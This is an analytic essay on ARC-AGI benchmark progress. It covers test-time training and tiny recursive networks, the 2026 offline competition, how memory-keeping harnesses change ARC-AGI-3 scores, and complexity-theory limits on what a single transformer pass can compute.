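The search in step 3 comes from another team, the ARChitects (2025). Their system builds an output one token at a time and abandons it once its total probability falls below a cut-off. They made the search 4.7 times as fast by guessing 16 to 32 tokens at once and then checking them, and used the time saved to lower the cut-off from 17% to 7%. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to at most 100%, so at most five answers could pass the old cut-off, and at most 14 can pass the new one.

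Test-time training also takes time that the system could spend on sampling. Trelis, in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, planned to use both but found that, with little compute available, drawing more samples from the original model might be better. Trelis generated programs, which can be checked against the demonstrations. NVARC outputs grids directly and has no such check, which may be why the two teams reached different conclusions.

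### Systems with almost no pretraining

Other researchers have left out the pretrained language model. The most extreme neural system is CompressARC, the 76,000-parameter network that starts from random values on every puzzle. It uses no training dataset and hardly any search (*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*). It looks for a short description from which the network can reproduce all the known grids, because a short description has probably captured the rule. The same description also generates the missing output. CompressARC solves about 34% of the public training puzzles, which are easier than the evaluation puzzles.

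The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), with 7 million parameters, does much better. It trains on public ARC puzzles and runs the same network over its draft answer many times, correcting the draft as it goes. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) simplified the design and slightly improved its scores. The next table shows results from several networks of this kind, none of which started from a language model.

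| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 20% | – |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Simplified TRM | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| URM | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Vakde's small transformer | 44% | 7% |

URM is a related design with twice as many layers and twice as much training, and its scores are for one attempt per puzzle instead of two.

To find out where such scores come from, ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a 27-million-parameter predecessor of TRM. HRM's designers had credited its two modules, one fast and one slow, loosely modelled on the brain. When ARC Prize replaced the modules with an ordinary network of the same size, the score hardly changed. Repeatedly correcting draft answers mattered much more, as did training on the demonstrations from the evaluation puzzles. A version trained only on those demonstrations kept most of its score.

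That last finding means that much of what looks like ordinary training in these systems is test-time training on all the puzzles at once. The small transformer in the table does this openly. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports that the whole process took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The network was trained on the public training puzzles and the demonstrations of the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden.

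People still supplied knowledge to these systems through the training puzzles and the design of the networks. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. *ARC Is a Vision Problem* (Hu, 2026) treated the grids as pictures and built in spatial assumptions, such as that an object is still the same object after it moves or changes size, which leave a network less to learn from examples. That model was also trained from scratch on ARC data, with further training on each test puzzle, and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1.

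Systems without neural networks take this further, because their designers write the basic operations by hand. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) describes one that solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, with up to 64 minutes for each, but only 3 of 120 in ARC-AGI-2. With a larger search budget, the system found more programs that fitted the ARC-AGI-2 demonstrations but solved no more puzzles, so extra search evidently can't make up for missing operations.

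Case and Danger (2026) scored higher with a similar approach in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. They combined it with NVARC and scored 31.53% in the competition. The gain over NVARC alone may be noise. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96% for the released NVARC model, and scores from repeated runs of identical NVARC set-ups had a standard deviation of about two points.

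All of the small networks in the table lose most of their score between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The scores of the original TRM and its simplified version fall by a factor of about six, while those of the best commercial models now fall by less than three points. One reason may be that ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules. Chen (2026) built another 7-million-parameter network for ARC-AGI-1 and found that its remaining errors involved counting, comparing and combining several steps.

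### The 2026 offline competition

The ARC Prize competition on ARC-AGI-2 is useful evidence because it fixes the test-time budget. According to Nguyen and Trinh, each entry has 12 hours on four L4 graphics cards, without internet access, to solve 240 hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* (2026) set a target of 85% on the private half of those puzzles.

The best score in 2025 was 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won in 2026 with 91.25%, and that three other teams passed 85%. The winning score rose by 67 points without a larger computer or a longer time limit. Part of the rise probably came from better software, which can get more reasoning out of the same hardware, and the rest must have come from what the models had learned beforehand and from better use of the time.

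Nguyen and Trinh's own entries show how much each can matter. They ran three open models under the competition's limits and scored them on the 120 semi-private puzzles:

| Model | How it solved the puzzles | Score |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | Test-time training | 33.06% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long reasoning, then a checked program | 44.03% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 125 billion (6 billion active per token) | Long reasoning with a program checker | 56.67% |

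Qwen3.8-27B improved from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the improvement came from better use of the 12 hours, and a small part came from fine-tuning on 1,036 of the model's own correct solutions. For example, the final system gave every puzzle one long attempt before trying any of them again. The computer could generate about 62,000 tokens per test grid, only slightly more than o3-preview used for one of its 1,024 samples on each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle.

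With the largest model, Nguyen and Trinh traded parameters for test-time reasoning. The model's weights took up so much of the graphics cards' memory that the system could work on only a few puzzles at a time. Each layer has 512 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and the model uses a few of them for each token. Nguyen and Trinh deleted all but 296 per layer and stored intermediate results more compactly. These two changes let the system keep 1.96 million tokens of working text in memory, up from 0.55 million. The pruned model gave them their best score.

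The first press coverage does not report how much pretraining the 91.25% system used. Faisal reports that all the winning solutions are open source, but neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names the underlying model. The four cards together have 96 GB of memory, enough for at most about 190 billion parameters at four bits each. It seems likely that the system used a pretrained model. Tufa Labs, which came second, had built its winning entry for an earlier ARC-AGI-3 prize around what ARC Prize (2026) calls a small open-source language model, and the Qwen entries also depended on one. This evidence is indirect, so the result shouldn't count for or against pretraining until someone has examined the code.

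Faisal also reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. This is slightly above Nguyen and Trinh's average for NVARC, which has about 50 times as many parameters and started from a pretrained language model. The smaller model had no general pretraining, though its developers may have trained it on any number of generated puzzles. It beat every entry in the 2025 competition but remains far below the average human tester's 60%.

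### Why this would not work on the commonsense suites

No comparable system exists for WinoGrande, HellaSwag or PIQA, and there are good reasons to doubt that one could. An ARC puzzle contains most of the information needed to solve it, but the trophy sentence leaves out the fact that large objects don't fit into small containers, and a network with random weights contains no information about trophies or English. Test-time training can't supply the missing information either, because the question comes with no solved examples to train on.

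The smallest GPT-3 model scored barely above chance on WinoGrande, even though it was larger than the from-scratch network in the ARC competition and was trained on 300 billion tokens. This result gives a sense of how much text a network needs.

Repeated sampling doesn't help much more. On a question with two options, ten random guesses will include the right one 99.9% of the time, so a correct answer among the samples doesn't show that the model can solve the question. Without a checker, the system has to choose an answer by majority vote. Suppose a model picks the right option 60% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. A vote among 25 samples raises the first group to 85% and lowers the second to 15%, so the average stays at 50%. Voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but it raises the score only if the model already picks the right option more than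 half the time on most of the questions it sometimes gets wrong.

A system could look up facts when it sees the question, but the knowledge would then be stored in a library instead of its weights, and the system would still need enough pretraining to read it.

The asymmetry comes partly from the tests' design. Chollet deliberately kept learned knowledge out of ARC, so a network without any can make progress there, while the commonsense suites test the knowledge that pretraining on text provides. The small networks show that large-scale pretraining isn't necessary to score about 60% on ARC-AGI-1 or 36% on ARC-AGI-2. It is still unclear whether matching people requires it, because these networks score far below the 97% and 98% that two people achieved on ARC-AGI-1 and the 60% human average on ARC-AGI-2.

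## Same model, different harness: ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Unlike grid puzzles, which show all the evidence at once, ARC-AGI-3 games reveal how they work only as players make moves, so players have to remember what they tried and what happened. How much a model remembers between moves depends on the harness, and better harnesses have raised some models' scores by tens of points without changing the models' weights.

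### How the games work

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and gets no instructions, not even about how to win. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level.

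The score for a completed level depends on how few moves the system needed:

S = (h/a)²

Here h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of moves among people who completed the level, and a is the number the AI system used. A system that needs 20 moves where people need 10 scores 25%. At 50 moves it would score 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt there. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves that affect the game count, so thinking doesn't lower the score. An overall score of 62.7% could mean that a system finished every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or that it matched the baseline but left some games unfinished.

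Most people would not score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Many testers did not finish. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, all 10 people who tried one public game completed it, but only 6 of 12 completed another.

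ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for the competition. The technical report describes the public games as easier than the others, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Scores from different sets are therefore hard to compare.

### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The provider adapter uses features of the model company's own software to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense older parts of a long conversation, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

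| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with both memory features | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
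| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at launch. The November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal.

### OpenAI's two settings

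OpenAI's July test is close to a controlled experiment, because the model and the games stayed the same. When OpenAI looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol was failing, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 40 frames fit, and one move can produce several frames.

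OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model generated about a sixth as many tokens. More test-time computation is not necessarily better. In the official harness, the model apparently used much of its output to rediscover things it had already worked out.

OpenAI had an interest in the result, and its headline figures don't separate the effects of the two changes. Its version also measured the limit in tokens instead of characters, but this probably made little difference because the grids use about one token per character.

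### Harnesses that have the model write code

Other developers got much larger gains by having the model write a program that simulates the game. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes this harness, called Schema. The model writes the game's rules as code, checks the code against everything that has happened so far, and tries out plans in the simulation before making real moves.

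With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, against 13.3% in the official harness. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 98.98%. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores themselves. They reran any game that scored below 80, using more reasoning effort for Sol and switching from Opus to Fable, and kept the higher score. This inflates the results somewhat, but it can't explain Sol's 82-point gain.

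A similar harness helped an even weaker model. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in the standard harness. With the harness described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), it scored 58.12% on the public games and fully solved 15 of the 25. The paper also describes how earlier versions of the harness could have leaked information to the agent, and how the developers closed the leaks they found.

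A program of this kind stores what the model has learned, exposes rules that don't fit the record, and lets the system search thousands of possible moves without any of them counting toward its score. Because it does all three, these results don't show how much of the gain came from better memory. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) calls it an open question whether a capable coding agent even needs to maintain such a program, since it could keep written notes and use short scripts when they help.

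Memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most results are self-reported, a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw had both and scored only 5.2% on the public games. Another system, Tycho, scored 100% at about the same cost, roughly $3,000, but its entry is two months newer and the two may not have used the same model.

Developers can also fit a harness to games they have already seen. ARC Prize showed this by building a harness on human replays, which scored over 95% on the public games. In a more realistic test, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tried those harnesses on the rest. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, one harness, from Duke, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The model could therefore read the grids and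 play through the standard interface, but a high score on familiar games may not carry over to new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games at six effort settings in both harnesses. The table gives each run's score and its average cost per game, which is the total cost divided by 55.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost per game, standard harness | Cost per game, provider adapter |
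|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $905 | $426 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $694 | $387 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $874 | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $740 | $342 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $678 | $330 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $475 | $315 |

The adapter raised the score at every effort setting, by 36 points at max effort and by 80 at low effort. Changing the effort setting shifted the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness, but by only three with the adapter. More thinking on each move seems to partly compensate for poor memory, perhaps because the model gets better at working out the game from scratch.

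Higher effort also made the adapter runs cheaper, probably because the model finished the games in fewer moves. At max effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It still cost about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses.

Oddly, "none" scored twice as high as "low" in the standard harness. ARC Prize runs each configuration once, so some of the 17.7-point gap may be noise. But if the games are independent, the standard deviation of the difference between two runs would be at most about eight points, even if every game were scored all or nothing. The gap is more than twice that, so it is probably real.

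### What "none" switches off

ARC Prize does not define the setting, which most likely switches off the private reasoning the model would otherwise generate before each reply. The model can still reason in the reply itself. The system prompt in the technical report calls for an action but sets no limit on what comes before it, and includes a statement that the entire reply will carry over to the next turn.

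ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact shorthand for objects, rules and unfinished plans, which it used for notes in its visible replies. One note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of planned changes to two mechanisms in the game. ARC Prize doesn't say which effort settings produced its examples, but a model that writes notes like these is reasoning, even when the notes are in its visible reply.

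This may explain why "none" beat "low". At low effort, the model may reason privately and put little in its reply, so the standard harness discards most of the reasoning. With private reasoning off, the model has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. The adapter results also fit this explanation, since the adapter keeps both kinds of text and "low" scores slightly higher than "none" with it. Comparing the length and content of the replies at the two settings would test the explanation.

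The cost of the "none" runs is weaker evidence of hidden reasoning than it looks. The run in the standard harness cost about $905 per game, the most of any setting, but much of that could have paid for rereading the conversation. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Astra's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written. If the model reread 175,000 tokens on every move, reading alone would cost $1.75 per move, and about 520 moves would account for the whole $905. Discounts for repeated text would lower the cost per move, so we can't tell from the total cost alone how much the model wrote.

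At "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting switches off private reasoning, the adapter has none to keep, so the increase must come from how it handles the rest of the conversation. Compaction could account for much of the increase, because summarising a long game involves deciding which rules and events matter. If private reasoning continues at "none", the result is even weaker evidence of what the model can do without reasoning.

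### Memory, training and visible reasoning

Poor memory clearly held scores down. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did much better when the harness kept more of their earlier work. But memory can't explain the difference between the two models:

| Model, at max effort | Standard harness | With both memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% semi-private, 13.3% public | 38.3% public |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% semi-private | 98.6% semi-private |

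The newer model scored 55 points higher on the same semi-private games in the same type of harness. With the memory features on, the gap was about 60 points, although the games were different. Some part of Astra's training must have helped, but as with the later gains on ARC-AGI-1, the scores can't show which.

A study of the earlier models' mistakes also suggests that poor memory was not their only problem. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used coding agents to compare 160 replays and reasoning traces with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings. In the most common failure, a model noticed what a move did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target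 picture.

Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules that didn't apply. They sometimes completed a level without understanding it. Opus beat the first level of one game in 37 moves while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required matching shapes and pushing, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

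A better memory would not have fixed that mistake, because Opus retained its theory and the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 instead often produced the right idea, then moved on to other theories without acting on it. ARC Prize describes this as a failure to compress observations into a rule, but it could also happen if the harness kept deleting the model's conclusions. GPT-5.5 scored much higher when it had to write and test a program, which supports this second explanation, at least in part. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is a little indirect, since its normal runs returned no reasoning traces and ARC Prize had to use a special mode that prompted it for explanations.

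Some smaller and cheaper models do well on ARC-AGI-2 but hardly get started on the games. These scores are from ARC Prize's results page, which does not label the harness:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.8% |

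Sonnet and Inkling are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3, so whatever raised scores on the grid puzzles did not automatically produce a model that could explore a new game. Some of the gap may come from the harness, since an adapter can't help a model whose maker offers no memory features, so the gap alone doesn't show that the games require a large model.

The offline competition gives another reason for caution about crediting results to model size. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, although its entry had to run without calling a commercial model. The report doesn't give the final model's size, but the team's winning entry for the June milestone used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that played by writing Python. That system also dropped old messages, but it could keep information in the program's variables. The team told ARC Prize that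 its gains came from better base models and from giving the model images, and that hand-crafted tools had made the system worse.

Astra's 96.7% at "none" therefore shouldn't count as a success for single-pass answers. Even if the model wrote only an action each time, it would still choose each move after seeing the results of earlier ones, and those results partly substitute for the chain of thought a model would use on a static puzzle. The score shows that a well-trained model with a good memory needs little private reasoning before each move, but not how well the same model would do on a problem it had to solve in one step.

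### Which harness is fair

When it launched the test, ARC Prize argued that official scores should not depend on specially built harnesses. People solve the games the first time they see them, without tools or coaching, and a general AI should be able to do the same. A shared minimal interface also makes it easier to compare different companies' models. On this view, choosing what to write down is part of the task, and a model that keeps poor notes has a real weakness.

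OpenAI objected that the official harness tested its model under conditions that neither its training nor its products used. OpenAI trains its models to think privately and keeps that thinking in the conversation, so they have had little reason to copy it into their replies. There was also a dispute about whether the interface was neutral. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, the test set-up caused part of the July gap between Claude Opus 5 (30.2%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (7.8%).

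François Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make companies harder to compare. ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score since September.

The remaining complaint is that people compare scores from different setups. OpenAI's launch post for Astra featured the 99.9% score, and many reports, including TNW's own, set it against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW later pointed out that the like-for-like figure was 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the gap between 7.8% and 99.9% came from the adapter rather than the new model.

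The adapter seems fairer than the standard harness for comparing a model with people, because human players can remember what they were thinking one move ago. A harness that lets the model write and run code is harder to defend for this purpose, because ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, while Fable's higher listed score, presumably also from an adapter, was 97.7%.

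## What theory says a single pass cannot compute

A model playing a game gets a new run through its network at every move, but it gets only one run when it answers a question immediately. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, identifies limits on what that one run can do.

### Width and depth

A transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most later language models, passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at the same time, using the previous layer's output for that position and earlier ones. Each layer's results can be used only by later layers, so a model with 12 layers can carry out 12 of these steps in sequence. A wider model, which has more numbers at each position, does more work in each step but gets no extra steps.

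Larger models usually have more layers, but the number of layers grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. The largest GPT-3 model has 1,400 times as many parameters as the smallest but only eight times as many layers (96 compared with 12). Written reasoning adds sequential steps much faster. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next token.

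Theorists describe these limits using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each turn some input bits into one output bit. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count the 1s in its input.

| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
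| AC0 | Circuits of fixed depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added | Multiplying, sorting, telling odd from even |
| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length | Tracking five cups through n swaps |
| P | An ordinary program whose running time is polynomial | Solving linear equations |

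"Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input length, such as its square or cube. Circuits in the three circuit classes must also have a polynomial number of gates. Each class contains the ones above it.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single pass through a transformer can only solve problems in TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and that the network stores each number using a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. That is enough to record a position in the text, but not to store the whole text in one number. Li and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), showed that if the number of bits is also constant, a single pass can only solve problems in AC0, a smaller class whose circuits can't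 tell whether a long list contains an odd number of ones.

Li and colleagues also proved that a transformer with T written steps can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can, roughly because it can compute one gate per step and write down the result. Every problem in P has circuits of polynomial size, so polynomially many written steps are enough for all of P. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) also shows that polynomially many steps are enough for P. It builds on a result by Feng and colleagues, who found a modular arithmetic problem that transformers can solve with written steps but probably not without them.

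A few written steps add little to what a transformer can compute. According to *LED* (2026), a transformer that writes only about log n steps is still limited to TC0 under the usual precision assumption.

### Tracking five cups

Suppose that five identical cups stand in a row, someone swaps two of them at a time, and the question is where each cup ends up. Call the cups A to E. A model that writes down every state would produce something like this:

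| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | B C E D A |
| Positions 1 and 4 | D C E B A |

Each line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so the thousandth line is no harder than the first, though the chain gets longer with more swaps.

A model that answers in one pass has too few layers to work through a thousand swaps one at a time, but it can merge them. In one round it combines the first swap with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, and in the next round it combines those pairs. Eight swaps take three rounds and a thousand take ten. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that transformers trained on this kind of problem learn to combine steps in groups. But if each layer merges pairs, four layers can cover only 16 swaps. A layer might merge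 more than two swaps at once, but theorists believe that no fixed number of layers would be enough for every number of swaps, n, if the network's width grows at most polynomially with n.

With two cups, the answer depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. With three or four, the problem breaks down into a few stages of counting, but with five it does not. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, proved that tracking five or more identical objects through a video is NC1-complete. Every problem in NC1 can therefore be rewritten as a cup-tracking problem, so solving cup tracking in TC0 would make TC0 and NC1 equal.

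Nobody has proved that they differ. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still treats this as a conjecture. Most theorists believe it, but this year they have been right about one related question and wrong about another. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI refuted one long-standing conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and shortly afterwards proved another, that the algebraic classes VP and VNP differ.

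### What small transformers do

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested these predictions on a close variant of the cup problem that uses only the 60 orderings an even number of swaps can produce. Small transformers that wrote down every state got every answer right for up to 128 steps. When filler replaced the written states, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as chance (1.7%).

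Without written states, a two-layer model tracked about 8 steps, a four-layer model about 30 and an eight-layer model about 110. Merging in pairs would reach 4, 16 and 256 steps respectively, so the two- and four-layer models got further than that, but the eight-layer model got less than half as far. These limits did not change when the input got longer, as the theory predicts.

He and colleagues call the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on a task its ceiling. A model that runs a fixed number of times in sequence cannot exceed this ceiling. Taking a vote among many direct answers produced in parallel should not help it do so, because parallel attempts add width and not depth. The theory therefore favours longer chains of reasoning over more parallel attempts. In the o3-preview runs, the long chain in each sample added depth, while the extra samples added width and raised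 the score by only 12 points.

They also tested four open models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) with their reasoning removed on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The models solved 13% to 33% of the problems, and the largest did best, but each scored 52 to 60 percentage points below its normal result. He and colleagues concluded that larger models solve more problems in one pass without reducing the number that need a chain of reasoning. This may be right, but forcing a model to answer in an unfamiliar format could explain some of the loss, and nobody knows how many of these problems a model could solve in one pass at best.

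### The serial scaling hypothesis

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) extend this theory to a general claim about AI progress. They argue that progress on many important problems, including reasoning and decision-making, requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. In their Sudoku example, extra people speed up an easy puzzle because many blanks can be filled in independently, but they help little with a hard one, where each blank depends on others.

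Their definition of an inherently serial problem is stricter than being outside TC0. They count a problem as parallel if circuits can solve it with a depth that grows as some power of log n, so cup-tracking is parallel, because merging takes only about log n rounds. Their own examples are harder. One is Rule 110, in which each cell in a row of zeros and ones changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. It has only eight rules, but predicting a distant row is as hard as any problem in P, so there is probably no way to skip most of the rows in between.

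A shallow network can sometimes make up for missing depth with more width, but it would need exponentially many weights and a matching amount of data. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the hypothesis rests on another unproved assumption, that some problems in P are not parallel. They add that it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and that a parallel method may handle most cases in practice or give answers that are close enough.

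A model can also add steps without writing text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it answers, which adds depth without adding parameters. *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey from January 2026, reports that a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models with tens of billions. It also cites evidence that many reasoning problems need depth more than they need parameters. The small recursive networks that did well on ARC use the same idea. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back in instead of words. A proof by He and colleagues shows that neither method overcomes the limits of a single pass if the number of repetitions is fixed. The number has to grow with the size of the problem, as the length of a written chain does.

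Some networks that read a text in order, updating a memory as they go, can do better than transformers in one pass. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reports that one such design, Gated DeltaNet, can in principle track any system with a finite number of states. The TC0 limit therefore applies to transformers and similar designs, and a different architecture might close some gaps without written reasoning.

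### Does this explain the record?

Written reasoning adds little on the commonsense suites, as the theory predicts. Resolving "it" in the trophy sentence means combining a few facts about sizes and containers, and even a longer sentence would rarely need many more steps, so a single pass has enough depth.

ARC seems to fit less well, although Liu and colleagues cite Chollet's 2019 paper, which introduced the test, among examples of problems that have resisted parallel scaling. Some ARC puzzles resemble Rule 110, for instance when a line has to travel across the grid and turn at each obstacle. But many others need few dependent steps. Filling a grid with one colour, rotating a shape or picking out the largest object takes only the kind of copying, counting and sorting that TC0 circuits can do. GPT-4o scored 5%, so it must have failed on plenty of these simpler puzzles too. If depth had been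 the main obstacle, models that answer directly should have done well on puzzles with few dependent steps and badly on those with many. Sorting ARC puzzles by the number of dependent steps and comparing the scores would test this properly.

The small size of ARC grids also weakens the argument. The theorems apply to inputs that grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal warn that transformers may solve hard problems easily when the input is small. An ARC grid has at most 900 cells, so any winding corridor in it is shorter than that. A network could follow the corridor in at most ten rounds by merging segments, doubling the distance covered each time. Even if each round took several layers, a model with 96 layers might have enough.

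Finding the rule doesn't have to be a serial task either. Program enumeration tests each candidate program independently, so a wide enough machine could test them all at once. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. With 100 basic operations, there are a million programs of three operations and a trillion of six. So puzzles that combine several rules, as many in ARC-AGI-2 do, are probably easier for a solver that can work in stages.

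A direct answer to an ARC puzzle also takes more than one pass. The model writes the output grid one token at a time, and each cell it has written becomes input for the next, so a 30 by 30 grid takes at least 900 passes. These passes are less useful than free reasoning, since everything the model writes has to be part of the correct answer and the first cell has to be right after one pass. Still, a model drawing a line could in principle extend it from cells it has already filled in, and a proof about a fixed number of passes does not cover this case.

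### What a model can express and what it learns

All of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. On one task that a TC0 circuit can solve perfectly, the models that He and colleagues trained without a chain of thought reached only 25% at 128 steps. They also trained models to write down only some of the states and do the few steps between them silently. These models stayed at chance, although four-layer networks had managed about 30 silent steps when trained differently.

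The same gap shows up in large models. He and colleagues described the 60-orderings problem in words to Qwen3-32B, as a series of rotations of an object. For four rotations, the model got 62% right with its full chain of thought and at most 3% without it. Four rotations should not exhaust the model's 64 layers, even allowing for the work of looking up each rotation in the prompt, because a two-layer network trained for the task can handle eight steps. The model also did no better without its chain on two easier versions that TC0 circuits can solve. Its failure therefore reflects what it had learned more than what a single pass can compute.

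Liu and Lee's shell game shows that models can fail a task people find easy for reasons the cup theorem does not cover. All the video models tested scored near chance with three identical cups and five swaps, but the theorem requires at least five cups and a growing number of swaps. The models also did badly after a single swap, and even with only two cups. Those that wrote out their reasoning often described swaps that had not happened. Fine-tuning a model to write down where each object was over time raised accuracy above 90%, so written steps did help once the model could identify what to write.

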